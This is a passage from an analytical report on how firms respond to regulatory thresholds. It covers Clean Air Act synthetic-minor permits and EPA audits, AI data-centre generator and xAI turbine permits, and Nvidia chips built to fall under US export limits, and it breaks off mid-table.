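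The timing of the reporting change also matters. The board proposed that small plants first report in 2012, on their 2011 emissions. If they did, most of them were already in Oumarou's data for the period before the market, and the change explains little of the 2013 clustering. If they started a year later, it could explain nearly all of it. The share of small emitters jumped between 2011 and 2012, which suggests the later start but would also fit a real response to the market.

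Power plants had to report under both rules even if they emitted less than 25,000 tonnes, so if the clustering appears when they are analyzed alone, the change in reporting did not cause it. There may be too few power plants for a precise answer.

Even a real cluster might partly reflect changes in how plants measure emissions rather than in how much they emit. A plant that files the short report can choose among EPA's methods for calculating emissions from fuel, and no outside verifier checks the result. One method might put a plant at 25,600 tonnes and another at 24,400. State staff receive the fuel figures and can repeat the calculation, which limits how far an owner could lower the total. Plants that burn wood or other biomass must report that carbon but in most cases owe no allowances for it, so a plant could report 40,000 tonnes and still be outside the market. If Oumarou's totals include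 this carbon, they place such plants above the threshold when they belong below it, which would make any cluster harder to see.

### How the two studies compare

The evidence from air permits is much stronger on whether owners respond. Ozaltun and colleagues have about 60 times as many yearly records as the 7,050 in Oumarou's regressions, though repeated records of an unchanged permit add less information than independent records would. They can also compare places with different thresholds, which helps to rule out explanations unrelated to the law. They have no data from a period without the rule. Oumarou does, but those data are much less useful if the rules on who appeared in them changed at about the same time.

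The models in both cases call for caution. Oumarou estimates that ending the exemption while holding total emissions constant would raise productivity, because firms that now stay at the threshold could grow. The paper reports this gain as 0.2 percent in its abstract but 0.02 percent in its results. The model also puts only 3.7 percent of firms below the threshold and 6.5 percent at it, whereas about 40 percent of the firms in the data are below. Because it leaves out so many small firms, it is a poor guide to how much their exemption lowers productivity.

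The Californian threshold applies to actual emissions, so if better data confirmed the clustering and the measurements were accurate, it would show that some plants emitted less carbon to stay out of the market. Even a much larger spike in air permits would not show that plants had cut their emissions, because an owner can often lower a plant's legal maximum without changing what it emits. For the same reason, a weaker response would be expected in California even if owners there dislike regulation just as much.

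## Whether the limits hold after the permit is issued

The permits clustered just below 100 tons record the limits owners have promised to meet. Whether a plant stays within its limits depends partly on how well the state wrote the permit and partly on whether anyone checks. EPA's internal auditors found problems with permit writing in 2021 and with inspections in 2024, but neither audit measured any plant's emissions. The clearest evidence of plants exceeding their limits comes from wood pellet mills.

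### Limits that inspectors could not check

For the 2021 audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General chose the natural gas extraction industry, which had about 2,220 synthetic minor sources in 2019, more than any other industry. These sources include gas wells and the compressor stations that move the gas. The auditors randomly selected eight SM-80 sites in Colorado and eight in Oklahoma. The 16 sites had 30 permits containing 523 limits.

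In 23 of the 30 permits, the auditors found at least one departure from EPA's guidance on practicably enforceable limits.

| Problem | Limits affected |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the permit or its file to support the figures behind the limit | 96 |
| Too little monitoring to show that a pollution control worked as well as assumed | 55 |
| No stated method for checking compliance (Oklahoma only) | 26 |
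| A period that was too long or unclear | 25 |

The audit's summary page gives the first figure as 102 of 529 limits. Some limits may have had more than one problem, so the share with any problem lies between 18 and 39 percent. The auditors chose the two states partly because both had many synthetic minors that might be emitting more than the threshold, so the results can't be generalized to the other 27,000 or so synthetic minor sources.

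Of the 96 unsupported limits, 41 relied on an emission rate that the auditors could not trace. One permit cited "conservative" rates from the Texas regulator, with no reference. Another 35 limits were based on the assumption that a control device removed a certain share of the pollution. For 20 of those, the assumed share was 95 percent or more, but the file contained no test result or manufacturer's guarantee to support it.

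If a permit does not specify how to calculate emissions, an owner whose usual method shows a breach can switch to a more favourable one. This may be lawful, but it does not reduce the site's emissions.

Some of the problems were plain mistakes. Nine of the 25 unsuitable periods came from a single Colorado permit, and the state blamed the permit's writer for the error. Another 14 came from an Oklahoma template that expressed limits in tons per year without specifying a rolling year.

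### What a few points of efficiency are worth

Many gas sites stay below the threshold by burning off their vapours in enclosed combustors. Colorado generally assumes that these devices destroy 95 percent of the volatile organic compounds. One site in the audit would have emitted 1,127 tons a year without a combustor. The table shows what the site would emit at different combustor efficiencies.

| Share of vapours destroyed | Emissions (tons a year) |
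|---|---|
| 95% | 56 |
| 94% | 68 |
| 91.1% | 100 |
| 60% | 451 |

A combustor that destroys 95 percent lets 5 tons in every 100 escape, so a drop of one percentage point raises emissions by a fifth. The site in the table could emit that much more and stay below the major source threshold. Another site had four combustors and permitted emissions of 95.05 tons. If one of the four fell to 60 percent for about six days, the auditors calculated, the site would emit 100.01 tons and become a major source, and its owner might never know.

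Nobody has good figures on how often this happens. In a 2014 study, EPA researchers found a combustor working at 60 percent efficiency at one of eight sites. Colorado officials told the auditors that field tests, which the companies carry out themselves, show 95 percent most of the time. Both results could be true, since a combustor can work properly for most of the year and still fail for six days.

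Most of the permits required operators to check that the pilot light was lit and that no smoke was visible. The auditors argued that neither check shows what share of the vapours the device destroys. EPA's air office replied that smoke would be visible if the device destroyed less than 95 percent of them, and that federal rules already covered the main conditions for good combustion. It added that many well sites have no electricity to run continuous monitors.

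The same excuse is less convincing for engines. Colorado required owners to check the temperature or pressure of engine catalysts every day, week or month, and to test the exhaust two or four times a year. Oklahoma required four tests a year but no frequent checks in between, so a catalyst that failed the day after a test could go unnoticed for three months.

State inspectors had visited all 16 sites on schedule and generally covered everything EPA asks for. But inspectors still have difficulty proving a violation when a permit doesn't state a method for determining compliance.

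### Who reads the permits

EPA hardly looked at these permits. Staff at its regional office for Colorado told the auditors that minor sources were not their responsibility, because headquarters wanted them to concentrate on major ones. The regional office for Oklahoma looked at a synthetic minor permit only if something drew attention to it, such as a press report, a complaint or a significant public comment.

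Oklahoma did not offer the required 30-day comment period for individual synthetic minor permits, so residents had little chance to comment. The state legislature fixed this, effective September 2021. EPA staff thought other states might have the same gap.

The auditors made five recommendations, and EPA accepted all of them:

1. Update the guidance on enforceable limits to explain how states should document the figures behind them (due October 2023).
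2. Review a sample of permits from several industries, and repeat the exercise at least every five years (due October 2024).
3. Consider stricter monitoring of combustors at the next review of the gas industry's standards (due by the end of 2024).
4. Put EPA's unwritten expectations into official guidance (due October 2024).
5. Find the states that do not allow public comment on synthetic minor permits, and get them to comply (due December 2023).

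One of EPA staff's unwritten expectations was that a synthetic minor permit should include any emergency generator on the site and limit it, for example to 500 hours a year. Colorado left generators out unless their own potential emissions took the site over the threshold.

By May 15, 2024, EPA had completed none of the five and had postponed the two due in 2023. Such delays are common at the agency. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) lists 78 recommendations that EPA had agreed to but not carried out by the end of May 2025. More than half were scheduled to take at least three years.

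There have been few signs of progress since the audit. EPA still directs data centre developers to the 1989 guidance that it had promised to update. Its July 2026 proposal would loosen the rule on public comment, so that the states the auditors wanted EPA to correct would no longer be breaking it.

### The 80 percent band

EPA asks states to pay closer attention to SM-80s, the synthetic minors whose potential to emit is between 80 and 100 percent of the operating-permit threshold. In most places that means 80 to 100 tons. Around Los Angeles, where the threshold for two pollutants is 10 tons, it means 8 to 10 tons of either one. Under EPA's monitoring strategy, each state or local agency should inspect these sources every five years and send EPA a list of them every two years.

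Such a band is useful because a plant's emissions rise by a fifth if its combustor's control efficiency slips from 95 to 94 percent. A plant that promised 90 tons would then emit 108, but one that promised 79 tons would emit only about 95.

The band works less well for plants with stronger controls, because it sorts plants by what their permits allow, which is a poor guide to what they would emit if their equipment failed. If a device that removes 99 percent of a pollutant slips to 98 percent, emissions double, and a plant that promised 55 tons emits 110. The gas site that would emit 1,127 tons of organic compounds without its combustor had promised 56. On that pollutant alone it would fall outside the band, even though a failing combustor could raise its emissions to 451 tons. A plant that could never emit more than 110 tons and accepted a cap of 85 would fall inside the band.

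The lower edge of the band also acts as a threshold. An owner who wants fewer inspections can accept a cap of 79 tons instead of 95. A plant that uses little of its potential may be able to meet the tighter cap without changing its operations.

### Two agencies without a list

Of the 31 largest state and local air agencies, only the Texas environmental agency and the South Coast district, which covers the Los Angeles area, had reported no SM-80s to EPA. The EPA Office of Inspector General examined both agencies and concluded in *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies ...* (2024) that neither had identified any since at least 2006.

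EPA knew about the omission in Texas. In January 2006 its regional office noted that the state had about 200 SM-80s, and the state agreed, but its later plans did not list them. In 2013 the regional office recommended that Texas identify them. The state declined, saying the Clean Air Act did not directly require it. EPA did not raise the matter in its next review, in 2017, and a Texas manager told the auditors that the state took this to mean EPA accepted its practice.

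Because Texas had no list, the auditors read 167 of the about 66,000 permit files and found 18 plants that might have been SM-80s at some point. Texas officials had not visited 11 of the 18 between 2017 and 2022, and some of the visits they did make may not have been full inspections.

The sample is good evidence that Texas has SM-80s but a poor basis for estimating how many, because the auditors picked the files by judgment and counted plants that might have qualified only in the past. About 11 percent of the files held a possible SM-80. Applying that share to all the Texas permits of the two types sampled would give about 6,000 such plants, 30 times the 2006 count.

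The Los Angeles district did have a list of 109 plants with a potential to emit at or above 80 percent of the threshold, and gave it to the auditors. It called the plants "conditionally exempt" and said EPA had never clearly told it to treat them as SM-80s. Inspectors had not visited 27 of the 109 between 2016 and 2021, and had last visited two of those 27 in 2008.

EPA's regional office questioned the list because its own database showed 41 of the 109 facilities as closed, including nine of the 27 that had gone without inspection. But the district had recorded inspections at five of those nine facilities, years after they had supposedly closed. The regional office's permit staff had reviewed 14 of the district's permits in 2016 and identified ten SM-80s, while its enforcement staff continued to accept that the district had none.

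Nearly all of the 27 uninspected plants were in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. The auditors raised this as a possible injustice, but the same is true of much of the Los Angeles area. The figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for the 82 plants that were inspected on time.

### EPA's reply

EPA answered that its monitoring strategy is only guidance. It said that 115 of 117 agencies identify SM-80s, and that Texas and the Los Angeles district had used their discretion to check minor sources in other ways. It asked the auditors to withdraw the suggestion that this had exposed the public to more pollution. EPA accepted one recommendation, which it said it had already carried out, agreed "in principle" with seven others, and said it would ask both agencies for lists. The auditors considered these commitments too vague and marked all nine of their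 recommendations as unresolved, including one added after EPA's written reply.

EPA was right that the audit does not show any extra pollution. The auditors did not read inspection reports or look for plants that had exceeded their limits. Local officials may also have made enough visits to the plants that mattered most. An EPA manager told the auditors that the Los Angeles district was "the gold standard in so many ways", and that traffic was a bigger problem there than minor plants.

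Neither EPA nor the district gave the auditors an adequate reason why the 109 plants were not SM-80s. EPA's lawyers said they knew of no law or regulation that would let the agency force states to inspect such plants, though EPA might be able to write such a regulation. For water pollution permits, by contrast, federal regulations require states to identify and inspect sources. An owner who accepts an air permit limit to avoid major-source rules therefore also moves the plant into a category that no federal rule requires anyone to inspect.

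### Wood pellet mills

Wood pellet mills show how a limit can fail from the start. The mills dry and press wood into pellets, and the heated wood gives off volatile organic compounds. Most were synthetic minors for new construction, where the usual threshold is 250 tons a year. In *Dirty Deception* (2018), the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit group, compared the permits and emission records of 21 American mills. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's summary of the study, seven mills had exceeded their limits and another four had permits that did not require the pollution controls they needed.

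Many of the permits contained only a cap, such as a limit of less than 249 tons of volatile organic compounds a year. The 1987 ruling on Louisiana-Pacific's wood-panel factories had rejected such blanket caps, but states were still writing them thirty years later for another part of the wood industry.

A limit on production alone would not have solved the problem, because regulators and owners had also underestimated how much the mills emitted. Suppose a mill makes 500,000 tons of pellets a year and its permit assumes one pound of organic compounds per ton. At that rate it would emit 250 tons, so its owner accepts a limit of 498,000 tons of pellets to stay at 249. If the true rate is two pounds, the mill emits 498 tons even if the owner keeps to the production limit and fills in the log accurately. Only a test of the exhaust would reveal the error, and the owner would then have to halve production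 or install controls.

EPA staff gave the auditors a similar explanation, that the industry was new and nobody understood its emissions well. One regional official singled out unproven emission rates for the coolers that the hot pellets pass through. This explanation is the mills' best defence, since an owner who relied on a rate the state had accepted did not submit a false report. It is weaker for any owner who had test results and did not act on them. The auditors do not say in their summary which of the seven mills, if any, were in that position.

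The count of seven comes from an advocacy group, and the auditors did not check it mill by mill. EPA officials did confirm potential problems with the industry's permits. The study also has some independent support from Louisiana, which reopened the permits of two mills after further testing and required both to obtain major-source permits.

The mills also show that more oversight does not necessarily catch this kind of mistake. A mill capped at 249 tons would normally still need a major-source operating permit, which comes with yearly compliance certificates and more frequent inspections. But a certificate based on the wrong emission rate repeats the error each year.

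### Plants that stop being major

Owners can also use permit limits to leave major status after years of meeting its requirements. A plant that can emit 10 tons a year of one toxic pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined, must meet a federal standard for its industry, which usually requires strong controls. Whether a plant can escape the standard by later reducing its emissions has been in dispute for three decades.

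In May 1995 EPA adopted a policy called "once in, always in". A plant that was a major source when it first had to comply with a toxics standard had to keep complying permanently, however little it later emitted. EPA withdrew the policy in a memorandum in January 2018 and replaced it with a rule in October 2020 (EPA 2025). These changes let a major source become a minor one, which the toxics programme calls an area source, by bringing its actual and potential emissions below the threshold.

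In September 2024 EPA restricted the rule by requiring plants subject to certain standards for persistent pollutants that build up in living things, such as mercury, to keep meeting those standards after reclassifying. Congress cancelled that restriction in June 2025 under the Congressional Review Act. *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a page kept by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), records that EPA reinstated the 2020 rule in January 2026. The Act also prevents an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again unless a later law allows it, so a future administration would find it hard to bring the 2024 restriction back.

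EPA argued for ending the 1995 policy on the grounds that it discouraged plants from cutting their pollution. A plant that could cut its emissions from 12 tons to 9 had no regulatory reason to do so, because it would still have to meet the standard. Environmental groups replied that plants already well below the threshold would be free to relax their controls and pollute up to it. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends on which plants reclassify. The table uses three invented plants, each emitting one toxic pollutant.

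| Factory | Emissions under the standard (tons a year) | Most it could emit after reclassifying with a 9.5-ton cap | Greatest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requires 95 percent control of 60 tons | 3 | 9.5 | up 6.5 |
| Standard leaves it slightly above the threshold | 12 | 9.5 | down 2.5 |
| Has already switched to a cleaner paint and has no use for more | 1 | 1 | none |

The first factory could let its controls fall from 95 to about 84 percent and remain a minor source. If every factory like it did so, total emissions would rise unless factories like the second outnumbered them by more than 2.6 to one. If factories like the first kept their controls at 95 percent, the change could only lower emissions.

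Estimates of the effect can therefore differ widely even when they start from the same figures for current emissions. Forecasts will show a large increase if analysts assume every reclassified plant will pollute up to its cap, and almost none if they assume owners will leave their equipment alone.

Plants near the Clean Air Act's general thresholds emit about a fifth of what their permits allow, which suggests that few owners pollute up to their cap. But those plants may emit so little because they run below capacity. The first factory would have a different reason to emit more, because running its controls less hard would save money on fuel and maintenance. Whether owners do this depends on how much the controls cost to run and on what other rules apply. Some states require the same equipment, for example, and some industries have separate, generally lighter federal standards for smaller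 plants.

Records from plants that have reclassified would be better evidence than forecasts. Researchers could compare a plant's reported releases before and after the change with those of similar plants that remained major sources. The comparison would be strongest where the exhaust was tested in both periods. However, a plant that is no longer subject to the standard may also no longer have to meet its testing and monitoring requirements, so the data could become less reliable just when emissions might be rising. A new permit that kept those requirements would avoid this problem.

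### What makes a limit bind

Some caps need little enforcement, such as a 143-hour limit on backup generators that run for 20 hours a year. Enforcement matters where the plant would emit more without the cap, because an owner tempted to exceed it will weigh the savings against the chance of getting caught and the cost if that happens.

If staying out of the major-source rules saves a plant $50,000 a year, an owner who breaks the cap for six years saves $300,000. In the Texas sample, officials visited 7 of 18 plants in six years. At that rate, even if every visit exposed the breach, the fine would have to exceed about $771,000 for the owner to lose money on average, compared with the $65,000 that Louisiana-Pacific paid. If poor permits meant that only half the visits exposed the breach, the fine would have to be twice as large.

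If a plant turns out to be a major source, its owner may face fines and may also have to fit controls to equipment that is already running. But if the owner only has to get the major-source permit that the plant should have had at the start, the owner has gained several years' delay. The owner then has good reason to accept a limit even when doubting that the plant can keep it.

Good records can make up for infrequent inspections. If a generator has a tamper-proof hour meter and its owner keeps five years of logs, an inspector who visits once every five years can check every hour the engine ran. Without a meter or log, the inspector learns only whether the engine is running that day, one of more than 1,800 in the five years. In that case, adding a meter would reveal more about how long the engine runs than doubling the number of inspections would.

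Measurement matters most when the owner doesn't know about the breach, because a fine can't deter an operator who hasn't noticed that a combustor's efficiency has dropped to 60 percent. If continuous instruments are impractical, as EPA says they are at many gas wells, regulators could give the owner credit only for the efficiency they can verify with the available checks. If they could verify no more than 90 percent, the gas site with 1,127 tons of uncontrolled emissions would have a potential to emit of 113 tons. To remain a minor source, its owner would have to process about 11 percent less gas or pay for better monitoring.

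## AI data centres and their air permits

A data centre can't tolerate power cuts, so most large ones keep rows of diesel generators, and some now burn gas to make their own electricity. Both give off nitrogen oxides, which count toward the Clean Air Act's thresholds. Data centres in Virginia commonly run their generators under minor-source permits. In Tennessee and Mississippi, Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without a permit, arguing that temporary equipment did not need one.

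### Generators in Virginia

Virginia is the world's largest data centre market. The state has approved 9,000 diesel generators of a type meant for emergencies, including 4,700 in Loudoun County, near Washington, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposes letting the generators run more often.

Virginia DEQ tells applicants that a minor construction permit can keep a site below the major-source thresholds through "practically and federally enforceable" conditions. Federal enforceability is more than EPA now requires, and it allows neighbours to enforce the limits too.

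In January 2025, Virginia DEQ issued Amazon a minor permit for a site in Chantilly, Loudoun County. The permit has 36 conditions, along with procedures for fuel-flow meters and a format for reporting exhaust tests. An inspector can use the metered fuel and the tested emission rate to calculate how many tons of pollution the engines emitted. EPA's auditors often found nothing to support the emission rates at the gas sites they reviewed in 2021.

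Amazon has similar permits for other sites. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate* (2023) covers emergency generators at one of them, and the agency has issued another for a building elsewhere in Chantilly. Each has its own registration number, which suggests that the state compares each site with the threshold separately. Amazon develops AI models and also rents out computers, and a generator permit does not show which of these a building is for.

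Companies often build data centres in phases, which complicates adding up their emissions. According to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Releases Three Air Permitting Guidance Documents*, the state may add together phases built within five years for a minor permit, but there is no time limit for the major-source threshold. If a company adds a building every four years, each with generators permitted to emit 45 tons, the third building takes the campus to 135 tons. That is over the 100-ton threshold in Northern Virginia, even though the third building comes eight years after the first. Trinity, which prepares permit applications, advises data centres to manage their permitted emissions carefully at every stage. A company that follows this advice will probably accept lower limits on its first building to leave room for later ones.

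Virginia DEQ guidance also recommends limiting all operation of gas turbines that run outside emergencies to "less than major source levels". It puts the emissions of a low-pollution turbine at 0.3 to 0.5 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, or 0.1 with a catalyst. At those rates, a 100-megawatt plant running all year would emit 131 to 219 tons without catalysts and 44 tons with them. The threshold therefore gives a company that wants constant power a reason to fit catalysts, which reduces actual emissions. A cap on rarely used backup generators may not.

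Virginia may also let data centres use their generators more often. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* describes a September 2025 state memo that widened the definition of an emergency. If the annual caps stay the same, generators could run for more of the hours already allowed, and some caps that now look too high to restrict them might begin to do so.

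### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Companies in Virginia need a permit before they begin any work on a project. Virginia DEQ (2023) gave one to Vantage Data Centers for a Loudoun County site with diesel generators and gas turbines. By contrast, xAI began installing turbines in Memphis in June 2024, to power a computer called Colossus, when they had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). The article also reported that xAI did not intend the turbines to be permanent.

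In late August 2024, local and environmental groups wrote to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, to object that xAI was running turbines without permits (*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits*, 2024). They counted nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts, and argued that at least the four largest needed permits even if they were temporary. The site later had as many as 35 turbines. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none had pollution controls, and that xAI applied for permits about six months after it started running them.

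The best account of the legal dispute is *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned collection of case documents with commentary that favours xAI's opponents. It quotes the county's reasoning that temporary turbines of any size are "nonroad engines", a category meant for engines that move from place to place. The county held that owners do not need a site permit for these engines.

The opponents replied that federal law excludes from the category any engine covered by the national standards for new stationary equipment. The turbine standard applies to turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and the smallest turbine in Memphis burned 60 million. The standard also covers turbines mounted on vehicles "for portability". The county had some support from EPA, whose regional office had long advised that turbines on a site for fewer than 364 days did not need an operating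 permit. But that advice did not settle whether xAI needed a permit to build.

### Was the Memphis site major or minor?

In July 2025 the county gave an xAI affiliate a construction permit for 15 turbines of about 16.5 megawatts each. The county put their potential to emit at 87.14 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and classed the site as a new minor source. The permit limited a rolling 12-month total, which xAI had to record monthly.

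If the turbines run all year, 87 tons is about 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour. At Virginia's rates for turbines without catalysts, the plant would emit 325 to 540 tons, well above the 250-ton threshold for new construction, so it looks like a synthetic minor source that depends on its pollution controls. By the opponents' estimates, the 35 temporary turbines could have emitted 1,000 to 2,100 tons, or 7 to 14 times the 0.08-pound rate.

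xAI said that the site would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to a statement printed by WREG, a Memphis television station. If the controls work as the permit assumes, replacing the temporary turbines cut pollution considerably.

The opponents' main objection was that the county left out emissions from turbines that were already running. When the county issued the permit, at least 22 turbines were running, and the permit did not cover 11 of them. Those 11 could emit at least 560 tons a year. If those emissions counted, xAI already had a major source, and the new permit was an expansion that needed a full review. The county counted them as zero because it considered the 11 turbines exempt. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that joined the appeal, argued that the county had issued the wrong type of permit and so let xAI avoid important oversight.

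Major status would have changed the monitoring requirements and emissions limits as well as the paperwork. The appeal compared xAI's permit with the county's draft for similar turbines at a nearby public power plant, which required continuous emissions monitoring and limits averaged over three hours. xAI's permit required neither, so its turbines could comply with the yearly limit and still produce high pollution for a few hours.

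In December 2025 the local appeal board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the case as moot because xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board did not decide whether the turbines had needed permits. In April 2026 the Shelby County Health Department announced in its *Public Notice* (2026) that it planned to convert the construction permit to an operating permit and cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The county again classed the site as outside major-source construction review. If potential emissions fall in proportion, they will be about 70 tons, below the SM-80 band.

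### The same argument in Mississippi

In July 2025 xAI also asked Mississippi about putting turbines in Southaven, just across the state line from its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Whitlock (2025) replied for the state four days later in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, writing that the turbines were exempt if each stayed attached to a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and was on the site for less than 12 months. He asked xAI to keep its pollution down because of the area's air quality, but set no limit.

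Whitlock's time limit applied to each turbine, not to the whole power plant. On that reading, a company could replace every turbine after 11 months and run a plant indefinitely without a permit. The opponents had warned of this kind of rotation.

By December 2025 the site had 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* describes six added by May 2026 that the plaintiffs say would be a major source on their own. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited regulators' emails showing 59 turbines. By the end of that month there were 69.

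xAI applied for a major-source construction permit for the permanent power plant. The NAACP (2026) objected to the draft permit in February, and the state approved the permit in March for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The table shows how regulators treated each group of turbines.

| Turbines | Capacity | Regulator's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, up to 35 temporary | about 420 MW | Exempt |
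| Memphis, 15 permanent | about 247 MW | Minor source |
| Southaven, first 27 temporary | 495 MW | Exempt |
| Southaven, 41 permanent | 1,200 MW | Major source |

Size may explain the difference between the permanent plants. At the emission rate implied by the Memphis permit, a 1.2-gigawatt plant running all year would emit about 423 tons. To get under 250 tons, xAI would have had to generate about 41 percent less electricity. The 15 turbines in Memphis could run all year and stay under that threshold. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since applied to build 35 turbines with a capacity of 748 megawatts in Texas, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026). At the same emission rate, they would emit about 264 tons if they ran all year. If the 250-ton threshold applies there, a cap that cut running time by slightly more than 5 percent would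 make the plant a minor source.

### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April 2026, claiming that the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, enough to make the site a major source of both smog-forming and toxic pollution. The plaintiffs later raised their nitrogen oxide estimate to more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). These figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, not measurements or court findings.

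xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no standing, and that it is unconstitutional for private citizens to enforce the Clean Air Act. Its best defence is that it had asked the state first and received written approval. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the plaintiffs' answer to the claim of mobility: each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two lorry trailers.

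EPA's actions have helped both sides of the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. In January 2026 it issued new turbine standards that, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, treat even a portable turbine as stationary if it has a long-term role at one site. The NAACP and its lawyers called this proof that no loophole existed. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, and *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the request. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because the department argued mainly that the lawsuit threatened national security since the US military used xAI's models, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

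Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on October 19 and xAI's on October 30. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The ruling weakens xAI's main defence, but Brown has not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut down, and xAI has paid no penalty in the case.

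The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. For one continuous violation from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to the October ruling, the maximum would be about $57 million, or roughly 0.25 percent of the planned cost of the Texas complex. For a company in a hurry to train models, that may be less than the cost of waiting for a permit.

In late July 2026 xAI agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). The agreement came almost exactly a year after the first turbines arrived, when they would have started to exceed the 12-month limit. In November the state upheld the permit for the permanent plant. By December 1 Colossus 2 had a grid connection that Musk said would supply almost a gigawatt, though the utility did not confirm the figure,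 according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026).

### What this means for training compute

AI developers and their contractors already plan around legal thresholds and exemptions. Trinity, which advised Virginia data centres on the 100-ton threshold, also sent Mississippi the running count of xAI's turbines. A developer facing a compute trigger could draw on people with this experience.

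But none of these companies is known to have used less computing to stay below an air threshold. A cap on generators that seldom run costs a data centre almost nothing. xAI kept adding turbines because its exemption depended on whether they were on trailers and how many months they stayed on site, not on how much they emitted. It accepted major status when a minor permit would have meant giving up a large share of its electricity. These cases suggest that developers will avoid a threshold when doing so saves time or costs little. They are weak evidence about whether a developer would train a smaller model to avoid a legal duty, since reducing training compute could make the model worse.

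## AI chips designed to fall just under US export limits

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports to China of AI chips above a set level of performance. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI models, has repeatedly responded by selling China a version that falls below the limit. Researchers can compare that version with the original chip, which Nvidia kept selling elsewhere, whereas in most of the earlier cases they had to estimate what firms would have done without the rule.

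The sales were lawful. The Chinese versions were weaker on the measure the rule used, but the gap was often much smaller in the work the government wanted to hinder.

### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to slow China's use of AI in weapons, military planning and surveillance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the new control covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits:

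- **Chip-to-chip bandwidth** of 600 gigabytes a second, which is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, leaving out its working memory.
- **Performance** of 4,800, which is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

The performance measure includes the bit length of the numbers because chips can do more operations a second on shorter ones. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800.

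The Bureau used the highest figures the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. It also counted any bandwidth a chip was "programmable to have", so a maker could not comply through a software setting the customer might undo. It would normally refuse a licence for a chip that reached both limits.

Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used data centre chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a performance score of 4,992. The A100's chip-to-chip bandwidth is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have chosen the limits to catch this chip. The newer H100 was far above both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 900 gigabytes a second.

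### A800 and H800: less bandwidth, the same computing power

Because the control covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two figures. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip bandwidth cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The company told reporters that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's bandwidth cut from 900 to 400. Both chips kept the originals' full computing power for AI work.

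Bandwidth matters in training large models because thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging results. But training slows by a smaller percentage than bandwidth falls. If an A100 spent a fifth of its time waiting for data from other chips, cutting its bandwidth by a third would make the training run 10 percent longer. For an H100 that waited just as much, the deeper cut would make the run 25 percent longer. A buyer could make up either loss with more chips, or with software that sends less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

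Nvidia could have brought the A100 under the limit by cutting its computing power by 4 percent instead of reducing its bandwidth. The H100 would have needed a cut of about 70 percent, so reducing bandwidth was a much smaller sacrifice for that chip.

### The rules of October 2023

A year after the first limits, officials rewrote them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that some chips outside the original control "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the bandwidth test, so cutting bandwidth no longer helped. In its place it used two measures:

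total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A chip that does 150 trillion of these combined multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The chip area used to calculate performance density includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

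For chips meant for data centres, the two measures worked together like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|
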